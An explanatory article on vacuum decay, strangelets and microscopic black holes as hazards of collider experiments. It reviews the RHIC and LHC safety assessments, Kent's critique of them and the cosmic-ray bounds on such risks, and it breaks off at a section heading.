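# Vacuum decay and other physics-experiment hazards for a superintelligent civilization

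## What the feared accidents are, and the energies involved

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical process in which a small region of space drops to a state of lower energy and then grows at nearly the speed of light, changing the properties of all the matter it reaches. Nobody has observed it. Physicists study it mainly as a problem in quantum field theory, but since the 1970s some have also asked whether an experiment could start it. People have also worried that an experiment could create a strangelet or a microscopic black hole, hypothetical objects that might in the worst case consume the Earth. All three concerns came up in public before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island began operating in 2000 and before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva did in 2008. The laws of physics permit far more energetic colliders than these. A civilization run by a superintelligence,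 meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, might build colliders a million or more times as energetic, and an argument that the LHC is safe would not necessarily apply to them.

### False vacuums

Quantum field theory treats every particle as a ripple in a field, a quantity that has a value at each point of space. Most fields have a value of zero in empty space, but the Higgs field's value is above zero. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that this value controls the masses of the other particles.

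A field's potential is a graph of how much energy a given volume of space holds at each value of the field. Moving a field away from the bottom of a valley in this graph takes energy, so a field at the bottom stays there. Physicists call this resting state a vacuum. If the graph has two valleys of different depth, the deeper one is the true vacuum and the shallower one is a false (or metastable) vacuum, which is stable against small disturbances. In classical physics, a field could stay in the shallower valley forever. In quantum mechanics, it can tunnel to the far side of the hill between the valleys without having enough energy to climb it. Measurements are not yet precise enough to show whether our own Higgs field is in a false vacuum.

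Vacuum decay starts with tunnelling in a small region, not across the whole universe at once. Coleman (1977), in *Fate of the false vacuum*, compares the process to the boiling of a superheated liquid, in which chance fluctuations produce small bubbles of vapour. Most of them shrink away, but occasionally one is large enough to grow until all the liquid has turned to vapour.

### The critical bubble

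The size at which growth begins follows from a short calculation. A bubble of true vacuum has a wall, and the wall costs energy in proportion to its area. Write σ for the energy per unit area (the wall tension). The inside of the bubble has less energy than the false vacuum it replaced, by an amount ΔV per unit volume. A bubble of radius R, at rest, therefore has the energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV.

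For small R the area term dominates and the energy rises with R, so the bubble lowers its energy by shrinking. For large R the volume term dominates and the energy falls with R. The energy peaks where the slope of E is zero, 8πRσ = 4πR²ΔV, which gives the critical radius R = 2σ/ΔV. The energy at that radius, 16πσ³/(3ΔV²), is the height of the energy barrier. A bubble of this radius is called the critical bubble, and any larger bubble grows.

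Take σ = 3 and ΔV = 2 in arbitrary units. The critical radius is then 3.

| Radius | Cost of the wall | Gain from the volume | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7 | 8.4 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 150.8 | 67.0 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 339.3 | 226.2 | 113.1 |
| 4 | 603.2 | 536.2 | 67.0 |
| 4.5 | 763.4 | 763.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1357.2 | 1809.6 | −452.4 |

A bubble that tunnels out of empty space has no energy to draw on, so it must appear at the radius where the energy of its wall equals the energy released inside it. That radius is 3σ/ΔV, or 4.5 in the table. A bubble that somebody builds only has to exceed 2σ/ΔV, but the builder must supply the 113 units of energy needed to reach that radius. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) distinguishes the two sizes. Other papers, including *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* (Okun, 2002), use "critical radius" for the larger one.

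The rate of spontaneous tunnelling is extremely sensitive to these quantities. Coleman's rate per unit volume has the form A·exp(−B/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and B = 27π²σ⁴/2ΔV³. With the numbers above, and units in which ħ and the speed of light equal 1, B is about 1,349 and the exponential factor is about 10⁻⁵⁸⁶. Doubling ΔV to 4 divides B by eight and raises the factor to about 10⁻⁷³. So a false vacuum can last many times the present age of the universe, and a modest error in the inputs can change its expected lifetime by hundreds of powers of ten.

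All of this assumes that the wall is thin compared with the bubble, which is true when the two valleys have nearly the same depth. Strumia notes that the Higgs potential does not meet this condition. Exact numbers for a Higgs bubble therefore have to be calculated by computer, but whether the bubble grows still depends on the balance between its surface and volume energies.

### What an expanding bubble does

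Coleman expected the bubble's starting radius to be around a fermi (10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton), give or take a few powers of ten. The wall accelerates so quickly that, by everyday standards, it moves at almost the speed of light from the start. Light from the bubble's formation would reach an observer only about 10⁻²⁴ seconds before the wall did, so there would be no warning. In his thin-wall calculation, all the energy that the decay releases goes into the wall, and the space behind it is empty true vacuum, with no hot debris. If the field concerned is the Higgs field, particles inside the bubble have much larger masses, and atoms as we know them cannot exist.

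Some physicists dispute that the wall would arrive without warning. Scientific American reports calculations by Dejan Stojkovic and colleagues in which stars and planets slow the wall, and a preprint describing the flash of light astronomers might then see. This could matter for a bubble that formed in a distant galaxy, but it would not help people who had made one in a laboratory on their own planet. The expansion of the universe limits the damage, because it carries sufficiently distant regions away faster than the wall can follow. The bubble can affect at most the future light cone of its starting point, which is every place and time that a signal sent from there at that moment could reach.

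*Gravitational effects on and of vacuum decay* (Coleman and De Luccia, 1980) added gravity to the analysis Coleman had published three years earlier. Gravity changes almost nothing as seen from outside, because the bubble's total energy is zero and so its gravity neither speeds up the wall nor holds it back. (If ΔV is small enough, gravity can prevent the decay altogether.) Inside the bubble, gravity matters much more. Our vacuum has an energy density very close to zero, so an appreciably deeper one has a negative energy density, and such a space expands for a while and then contracts. A perfectly uniform interior would survive the contraction, but a real one contains slight leftover ripples in the field, which grow as the space shrinks until the interior collapses under gravity, as a contracting universe would. The collapse takes microseconds or less. For a ΔV nearly a thousand times the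 energy density of an atomic nucleus, the distance that sets the time is 0.8 kilometres, which light covers in about three microseconds.

Coleman and De Luccia concluded that this result rules out the hope that the new vacuum, though fatal to chemistry, might some day contain "at least some structures capable of knowing joy". Their conclusion depends on the new vacuum's energy density. If it were exactly zero, the interior would be ordinary flat space and would not collapse.

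### Strangelets and microscopic black holes

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of up, down and strange quarks in roughly equal numbers. Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. The physicist Edward Witten conjectured that matter with strange quarks added might be more stable. For that to be true, its energy per baryon (per three quarks) must be below about 0.93 GeV, the figure for the most stable nucleus, according to the thesis *Strangelets* (2019). A gigaelectronvolt (GeV) is a billion electronvolts, about the energy of a proton at rest. If the condition holds, a strangelet that met a nucleus could absorb it, releasing energy, and then absorb others until it had converted the planet. Its size and charge could both prevent this. Surface effects make small lumps unstable, and the smallest stable strangelet would have between 50 and 200 baryons, according to *Strangelet Searches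 from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2025). Equal numbers of the three quarks would have no net charge, but strange quarks are heavier and so slightly scarcer, which gives a typical strangelet a small positive charge, according to *Strangelets in Cosmic Rays*. It would therefore repel nuclei, which are also positive. Nobody has identified a stable strangelet in cosmic rays or colliders, and it is unclear whether strange matter exists even in bulk, according to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008).

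A microscopic black hole is one small enough that colliding particles might create it. A mass M becomes a black hole when it fits inside the radius 2GM/c², where G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. For two colliding particles, this becomes possible at around the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity should be strong. The radius is then about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly 10²⁰ times smaller than a proton. The LHC falls far short of that energy, and the question arose there only because some theories with extra dimensions of space lower the Planck energy to as little as 1,000 GeV, an idea that Okun in 2002 called "a kind of a daydreaming". One fear is that such a black hole would settle inside the Earth and swallow it. But according to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes lose energy by radiation, and the smallest would disappear in a fraction of a second.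 The other fear is catalysis, in which an object speeds up vacuum decay. Bubbles in a fizzy drink form on the side of the bottle because the glass supplies part of their surface, and according to some disputed calculations, a tiny black hole would similarly help a bubble of true vacuum to form.

### Collision energy

The energy of a particle beam can be a misleading guide to what the beam can make. A moving particle that strikes one at rest brings momentum with it, the debris has to carry that momentum onward, and the energy of the onward motion cannot go into anything new. What counts is the collision energy, the energy available in the frame where the colliding particles have zero total momentum. For two protons of energy E that meet head-on it is 2E. For a proton of energy E that hits another at rest, it is

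√(2mE + 2m²), or very nearly √(2mE) when E is large,

where m is the proton's mass, 0.938 GeV in units where the speed of light is 1. (The formula comes from subtracting the square of the total momentum from the square of the total energy.)

*Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) reviews LHC data from collisions at 13,000 GeV, with 6,500 GeV in each beam. If one of those beams hit a stationary block of hydrogen, the collision energy would be only 110 GeV, less than a hundredth as much. With a stationary target, collision energy grows as the square root of beam energy, so a beam a hundred times as energetic gives only ten times the collision energy.

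Okun gives a collision energy of about 1,200,000 GeV for two lead nuclei in the LHC, but this is spread over some 400 protons and neutrons, so each colliding pair has under 6,000 GeV. An older CERN experiment that fired lead nuclei at a fixed lead target reached about 17 GeV per pair.

The steps that matter for the rest of the subject are these, all for single pairs of particles:

| | Collision energy (GeV) | Multiple of the LHC | Energy needed to reach it by hitting a proton at rest (GeV) |
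|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, proton beams | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 1 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Most energetic cosmic ray seen, striking a proton at rest | 7.5 × 10⁵ | nearly 60 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Instability scale | 10¹⁰ | about 770,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Planck energy | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10³⁷ |

The record cosmic ray, nicknamed the Oh-My-God particle, carried about 50 joules, the energy a five-kilogram weight gains by falling one metre. The table assumes that it was a proton, but Strumia notes that observatories have not been able to determine what the most energetic rays are made of. If it was an iron nucleus, the energy would have been divided among 56 protons and neutrons, and each would have collided at about 10⁵ GeV, still several times the LHC's collision energy.

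The instability scale is the Higgs field value beyond which the potential of the Standard Model (the accepted theory of particle physics) turns downward. Current best estimates put it at about 10¹⁰ GeV. Colliding two particles at that energy is not enough by itself to make a critical bubble; that energy only marks where the possibility becomes a serious question. The Planck energy is roughly the energy in a full tank of petrol, but it is difficult to put that much into two particles.

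### What nature has already tried

Okun worked out the decay of a false vacuum with Igor Kobzarev and Mikhail Voloshin in 1974. He recalled that his back shivered when it first occurred to him that a collider might create a bubble. He calmed himself with the thought that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe. A few months later he told Andrei Sakharov about the bubble. Sakharov replied that "such theoretical work should be forbidden" and rejected Okun's reassurance, saying that nobody had collided two nuclei of lead. Coleman's 1977 paper ends with a list of open questions, including how to estimate the chance that two very high-energy particles produce a bubble.

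Sakharov was wrong about lead, as far as anyone can tell, because heavy nuclei do collide in space. But he was right to ask for a closely matching natural precedent. It has to match the experiment in energy, in what collides, and in how many particles collide at once. Experiments fall into three groups by that test.

Some experiments repeat what cosmic rays do routinely. These include any collision of two protons below about 10⁵ GeV, whatever the most energetic cosmic ray on record was made of, and everything the LHC does with protons. Rays of the necessary energy have been hitting the Earth's atmosphere for as long as it has existed.

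Other experiments have only rare natural precedents. According to the last column of the table, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton would need more than a hundred million times the energy of the most energetic ray on record to reach the instability scale. Natural collisions can reach this scale only when two of the most energetic rays meet head-on. Strumia cites an estimate of about 10¹¹ GeV for the most energetic such collision so far. The number of these collisions depends heavily on whether the rays meet only in open space or also inside the compact objects that accelerate them. Astronomers have not identified those objects, so any reassurance drawn from the collisions is also uncertain.

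The last group has no known precedent. It includes collisions of two particles at the Planck energy and experiments that bring a great many particles of enormous energy to one point at one moment. Strumia calculates that a critical bubble of the Higgs field contains on the order of a thousand Higgs bosons, and that a thousand cosmic rays have never collided together at energies near the instability scale, even under the most generous assumptions about their sources. Okun's appeal to the early universe provides little evidence of a precedent. The forum essay *Destroying the universe* points out that the firm evidence for a hot early universe reaches only a few thousandths of a GeV, and that the far higher temperatures most physicists assume are an extrapolation. Even if those temperatures did occur, heat adds a further barrier that helps hold the Higgs field in place, and a hot gas of particles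 in random motion is very different from a thousand Higgs bosons converging in a coordinated way.

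## Strangelets and black holes in the safety reviews of RHIC and the LHC

In July 1999, a few months before RHIC was due to start, Scientific American printed a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the black hole in his reply but added, apparently as an afterthought, that RHIC might produce strangelets. He also said that a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but many questions about RHIC's safety soon appeared in the press. The director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, which runs RHIC, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the disaster scenarios. Three theorists at CERN, which was building the LHC, wrote a separate assessment.

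RHIC collides gold nuclei at 200 GeV per colliding pair of protons or neutrons, and physicists expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its first ten years. The Brookhaven panel devoted most of its report to strangelets. It dealt quickly with black holes, because gravity in such a collision is at least 10²² times too weak to form one. For vacuum decay, it relied on the number of similar past cosmic-ray collisions.

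### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, named four conditions for a strange-matter disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without external pressure. Small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds, long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material. A collision of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make a strangelet. The most stable form of strange matter would have to carry a negative charge. The strangelet would also have to survive collisions with nuclei as it slowed down, and then grow without interruption.

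The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would gather electrons around itself and behave like an unusually heavy atom, whose charge keeps other nuclei away. Jaffe and colleagues calculated how often a strangelet of charge +6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature, and got about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times per second. A negative strangelet would attract nuclei, and its growth would go as follows:

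1. The strangelet comes to rest, and a nearby nucleus captures it.
2. It drops into the lowest orbit around the nucleus and absorbs several protons and neutrons, which releases energy and makes its charge positive.
3. It captures electrons, which turn some of its up quarks into down or strange quarks, until its charge is negative again.
4. It attracts another nucleus, and the cycle repeats. A larger strangelet has more quarks that can capture electrons, so the growth is exponential.

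Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, followed the process further. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet becomes too heavy for the ground to support and falls to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it is larger than an atom, and gravity and heat can then drive matter into it whatever the sign of its charge. It might eventually convert the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. If the reaction ran away, the release of energy would look like a supernova.

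This growth could stop if the strangelet reached a size at which its stable charge is positive, if no slightly larger strangelet were stable, or if the energy from each capture broke it apart. Jaffe and colleagues did not rely on any of these possibilities, because the theory of quarks is too hard to solve for strangelets.

### The case from theory

Theory is more informative about the earlier steps. Strange matter tends to be positively charged because it has slightly fewer strange quarks than up or down quarks. A strong enough force between quarks could make it negative, because that force repels strange quarks less than the others. But the same repulsion pushes the lump apart, so it also tends to make the matter unstable.

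Making a strangelet at RHIC is harder still. A strangelet's binding energy would be at most tens of millions of electronvolts per particle, while the temperature in a collision corresponds to a hundred million or more. Physicists compare making a strangelet under these conditions to producing an ice cube in a furnace. A negatively charged strangelet would also need unusually many strange quarks. One with 20 baryons and charge −1 would contain 22, while one of the same size with charge +4 would contain 12.

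Jaffe and colleagues quantified this with data from the AGS, an older and less energetic accelerator at Brookhaven. Each extra baryon in a clump multiplied the yield there by about 0.02, and they applied a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. Nearly every collision makes a deuteron, which has two baryons. Going from a deuteron to a clump with 20 baryons and 22 strange quarks gives a yield of 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or about 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision. The chance of making one in ten years of running is 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The estimate is generous in one respect, because it assumes that every such clump becomes strange matter. It also assumes that strangelets form by the same gradual clumping as nuclei. Larger strangelets are more likely to be stable but harder to make. At 0.02 per baryon, going from 20 baryons to 30 lowers the yield by at least a further factor of 10¹⁷.

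### The survival of the Moon

Jaffe and colleagues also looked for a natural version of the experiment. The Moon has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays, so iron nuclei among them strike iron in the lunar soil. About 6 × 10¹⁰ such collisions happen every second at AGS energies, or about 10²⁸ over the Moon's lifetime. If any had left a dangerous strangelet at rest in the soil, the Moon would now be strange matter.

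But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray moves forward through the Moon's soil and may shatter on a nucleus before it stops. The panel allowed for this by dividing the number of collisions by a million. The Moon's survival implies that the chance of disaster per collision is below roughly one over the remaining number. Multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound on the chance of disaster at RHIC.

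| Natural collision on the Moon | Number so far | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

"Gold" here means any nucleus about as heavy as gold or heavier. The bound in the last row, the closest match to RHIC, is above 1, so it does not limit the probability. The panel put most weight on the first row, arguing that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. Both claims are reasonable but rest on theory, and the factor of a million also depends on the strangelets' expected speed.

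### The supernova bound

Dar and colleagues tried to avoid relying on such theory by making the worst assumption at each step. They supposed that only collisions of very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above make strangelets, and that the strangelets always emerge nearly at rest relative to the collision's center of mass. At RHIC they would be slow enough to survive and settle in the building. Strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would move at almost the speed of light and break up on the first nucleus they hit, so the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe.

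The natural equivalent of a collision in a collider is a head-on collision between two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy. These are rare, but interstellar space is large enough for many to occur. Let p be the chance that one such collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that ten billion years of collisions would have left 10⁻⁴¹p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy. The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of space, so the average star would contain 10¹⁶p strangelets.

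A galaxy with 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would therefore lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶p of them per year, each in something like a supernova. Galaxies of that size have fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a new type half as common. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶p must be less than 2.5 × 10⁻³, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC over ten years is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets consume stars much more slowly than they consume planets, the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

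This argument also has a loophole. Suppose a dangerous strangelet lasts longer than 10⁻⁷ seconds but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. One made at RHIC would have time to stop and start growing, while one made in space would decay harmlessly before any star took it in. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that the relevant decays take at most 10⁻⁷ seconds, so they found the idea contrived. Still, they conceded that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory bound. They added that finding a way around the bounds does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

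### Kent's criticism

In the first versions of their papers, both groups presented the observational bounds as sufficient on their own. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that they were far from sufficient. He multiplied each bound by the world population, then about six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths for a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 60,000 for the panel's weakest usable bound, 10⁻⁵. Kent argued that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that by the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the same expected number of deaths occurring with certainty.

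Some of the original wording was hard to defend. Kent reports that the first version of the Brookhaven paper described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but their bound allows a better than even chance of destruction within that time. In a 2015 note, Kent pointed out that the Moon bounds are also less firm than they look. Each is set at the level where one dangerous strangelet would be expected in the Moon's lifetime, and at that level the Moon would still have a 37 percent chance of surviving. Bounds that hold with 95 percent confidence would be three times as high.

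Kent took a stricter standard from British rules for radioactive waste disposal, which call for efforts to reduce risk until the annual chance of serious harm to the most exposed people is below one in a million. Such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the death of the whole population requires an annual risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. If future people count equally, and ten billion people at a time would live for a century each over the next billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives and the limit falls to 10⁻²².

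The physicist Alvaro De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population, according to a New Scientist report that Kent quotes. The Brookhaven panel revised its paper after hearing Kent's criticism. It removed the reassuring descriptions, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent accepted the revision as a scientific answer but not as a political one. As he understood it, the government had approved RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven was still directing readers to that version on its website.

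Kent also considered replies that the panel had not made. One is that RHIC has benefits, including some chance of a discovery that saves many lives. He agreed that these could justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible. Another is that the annual probability of an asteroid large enough to threaten human survival hitting the Earth is perhaps 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹, so a smaller risk hardly matters. He answered that people are not normally entitled to impose an avoidable danger on others just because an unavoidable one exists.

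Kent's calculation is right about the bounds, but they are compatible with a risk of exactly zero, which Kent himself said current theory implies, so 120 is not an estimate of how many people RHIC would kill. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, does not challenge the theoretical case for safety. The figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ would meet even his strictest limit, but nobody can be nearly that confident in the model that produced it.

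### Counting natural LHCs

The LHC's safety review had to address black holes more fully than RHIC's had. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that later advances in string theory undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to rule them out, and that under some theories with extra dimensions the LHC could produce them. CERN therefore commissioned a new safety assessment before the collider started up in 2008. Four of the five physicists who wrote it worked at CERN, although Kent had urged that such reviews involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

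The group first compared the LHC's collisions with those that cosmic rays have already caused. About 10¹⁷ proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the collider's planned life. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun. They have done so about 10³¹ times across all the stars in the visible universe, with some 3 × 10¹³ more every second. A separate count, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), gives twice as many collisions on the Earth.

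### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

These totals don't settle the matter, because the products of cosmic-ray and collider collisions can move at different speeds. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so whatever they make may be moving slowly. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest and sends its products onward at nearly the speed of light. A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might stay and grow. In that case, the Earth's survival under cosmic rays would not be evidence that the LHC is safe.

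Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined this gap in detail. They expected any such black hole to vanish by Hawking radiation in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. They also expected it to decay on more general grounds, because the quarks that formed it carry no property that would prevent it from turning back into ordinary particles. But no experiment has observed Hawking radiation, so they asked what would happen if it did not exist.

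Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that collide to make them are charged. Matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. The Earth can stop a singly charged black hole with a mass of up to about 7,000 GeV, and the Sun can stop one of well over 100,000 GeV. Both would have collected many of these black holes by now, so black holes that stay charged cannot be dangerous.

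A neutral black hole is harder to rule out. It would interact only through gravity, and on a rough estimate it would hit about one particle while passing through the Earth. Stopping it would take around three million kilometres of rock, and the Sun is not thick enough either. Most black holes made at the LHC would also escape, since few would be slower than the 11 kilometres per second needed to leave the Earth, but a small fraction could stay.

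This danger would require black holes to lose their charge but keep their mass. The process that removes the charge depends on the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other, but they tested the possibility anyway.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star like the Sun, with most of the star's mass packed into a body about the size of the Earth. At the densities in the centres of some white dwarfs, a black hole's stopping distance falls from three million kilometres to about 1.5 kilometres. In a neutron star, which is even denser, it is at most a tenth of a millimetre. Cosmic rays also hit these stars, so if the collisions make stable black holes, the stars should have trapped some.

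How quickly a trapped black hole grows depends on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity changes from the familiar inverse-square law to the much steeper law of the extra dimensions. A larger crossover radius means that a growing black hole keeps its extra pull for longer. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a dense star, and they obtained two results:

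- If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would need billions of years to grow significantly.
- If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be a billion or more years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible value. With seven dimensions of space and time, for example, the black hole would take at least six billion years to consume the Earth. For most of that time it would release at most about 10 billion watts, compared with the 40 trillion watts that already flow out of the planet's interior. With six dimensions it might need only 100,000 years or less, and the argument then depends on the stars.

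This is stronger evidence than RHIC had for strangelets, because most of it concerns how a small, heavy object attracts distant matter, which physicists understand well. It still depends on astronomical assumptions, because enough cosmic rays must reach the star's surface despite its magnetic field, and their composition affects how many black holes they make. Giddings and Mangano assumed the unfavourable case, in which most of the rays are heavy nuclei.

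### Strangelets at the LHC and at later machines

The LHC also collides lead nuclei. Dar and colleagues had warned that their supernova bound was about 50,000 times weaker for these collisions than for those at RHIC. By the same arithmetic as before, that bound would allow a risk of up to about one in a thousand over ten years. They recommended finding better limits or relying more on theory.

The 2008 review relied on theory supported by measurements from RHIC. The proportions of the particles that RHIC produces, including those with three strange quarks, match what a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees would give off. Collisions at the LHC are at least as hot and spread the original protons and neutrons more thinly, so they should make fewer strangelets than RHIC, if strangelets exist at all. The data also removed a possible exception to this argument. RHIC's hot matter flies apart within 10⁻²³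 seconds, much too soon to cool slowly by giving off strange antiquarks, a process that some theorists had proposed would leave a lump rich in strange quarks. Collisions of copper nuclei at RHIC behaved like those of gold, which supports the panel's earlier use of iron as a substitute for gold.

Collisions in a larger proton collider would have fewer natural equivalents. CERN has studied a successor to the LHC with a collision energy of around 100,000 GeV. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 50 times as much energy to match that as to match the LHC, and on the approximate spectrum that Giddings and Mangano use, rays above that level are about 2,600 times rarer. Some 10¹⁹ would still have hit the Earth, or about a hundred for every collision in one LHC detector. But if the most energetic rays are iron nuclei, only those near the highest energy ever recorded would match the new collider, and the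 Earth's survival would be almost no evidence of its safety. The composition of these rays makes little difference to the safety of the LHC.

### Premises that fail for larger machines

The reviews depend on several facts about present colliders that a far more capable civilization could change. Natural collisions now reach higher energies, but a collider would surpass those with targets at rest once it reached somewhere between 10 and 60 times the LHC's energy. Natural collisions have also been far more numerous. A civilization that ran a million LHCs would produce more collisions than have ever occurred naturally on Earth, though not more than have occurred on the Sun.

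The furnace argument applies to strangelets that form by accident in a hot collision. Somebody who wanted strange matter could try to assemble it cold, which would make the low yield at RHIC irrelevant. The only remaining protections would be that small strangelets are expected to be unstable and positively charged, and nobody can yet calculate either property from first principles.

The reviews similarly deal with black holes of a few thousand GeV, which should evaporate at once and could exist only if space has extra dimensions. A black hole of 10¹⁵ grams, about the mass of a small mountain, needs no extra dimensions and would take longer than the present age of the universe to evaporate. Giddings and Mangano calculate that one trapped inside the Earth would take at least 47 million years to consume the planet, and that a heavier one could take less.

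Both reviews assume that the machine sits on an inhabited planet. An advanced civilization could build it in empty space, where a strangelet or a small black hole would have little matter to absorb. Distance would not protect against vacuum decay, because a vacuum bubble needs no matter to grow.

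## What cosmic-ray collisions show about the vacuum

A strangelet or a black hole made in deep space would do no harm on Earth, so the safety reviews had to work out where each one would come to rest. Vacuum decay is simpler to assess because a bubble that formed anywhere in our past light cone (every place and time from which a signal at the speed of light could have arrived by now) would already have reached us. The bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light regardless of how the particles that made it were moving. Since no bubble has reached us, none of the natural collisions in that enormous region triggered vacuum decay.

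Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, used this reasoning to ask whether new accelerators might trigger vacuum decay. Colliders could exceed the energies of cosmic-ray collisions in the Earth's atmosphere later this century, as Hut notes in *Vacuum Stability*, so he and Rees counted collisions between two cosmic rays in open space. They concluded that our past light cone has survived some 10⁵ collisions at 10¹¹ GeV or more. Nobody could be here to record a decay in that region. This observer selection effect weakens the inference from survival but does not affect the collision count.

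### The estimate

Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, reconstruct the calculation, which has four steps:

1. The number of rays above 10¹¹ GeV that reach the Earth implies a density in space of about 10⁻²³ per cubic metre, or one in a cube 46,000 kilometres across.
2. The cross section is the target area that one ray presents to another. For a collision that concentrates the full energy, it is roughly the square of the particle's quantum wavelength, so it falls as one over the energy squared. At 10¹¹ GeV it is about 10⁻⁵² square metres.
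3. Density times cross section times the speed of light gives the chance that a particular ray hits another, 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ per second. Multiplying by the density again gives 3 × 10⁻⁹⁰ collisions per cubic metre per second.
4. In ten billion years, light has had time to arrive from a volume of about 10⁷⁸ cubic metres. That volume times the age of the universe, 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, gives about 8 × 10⁵ collisions, which Hut and Rees state as 10⁵.

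Later measurements have lowered the result. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina found that cosmic rays become much rarer above about 3 × 10¹⁰ GeV. Using its data, Mack and McNees calculate only a few thousand collisions. They also doubt that these rays fill space evenly, because the most energetic ones lose energy to microwave radiation left over from the early universe and so cannot cross cosmological distances. If only rays below about 3 × 10¹⁰ GeV are counted, the highest collision energy is about 6 × 10¹⁰ GeV, which is still above the instability scale.

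The number of collisions matters as well as their energy. A few thousand harmless collisions at 10¹¹ GeV limit the chance of a decay to roughly one in a few thousand per collision, which is too weak a limit to show that a machine could safely make a million of them. Natural collisions are far more common at lower energies. Their rate depends on the density of rays squared times the cross section, and since the density and the cross section each fall roughly as the square of the energy, the number of collisions falls as the sixth power. At 10¹⁰ GeV there should have been several billion.

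Cosmic rays have produced far more collisions at the energies of existing colliders. Hut extended the argument to heavy nuclei in 1984, and Jaffe and colleagues updated his count for RHIC. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred at RHIC's energy in our past light cone, so the chance that ten years of such collisions at RHIC would trigger a decay is at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron, and each collision needs two of them, so the limit for gold is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* applies the same reasoning to vacuum bubbles, counting collisions throughout the visible universe rather than only those on Earth.

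### Protons or nuclei

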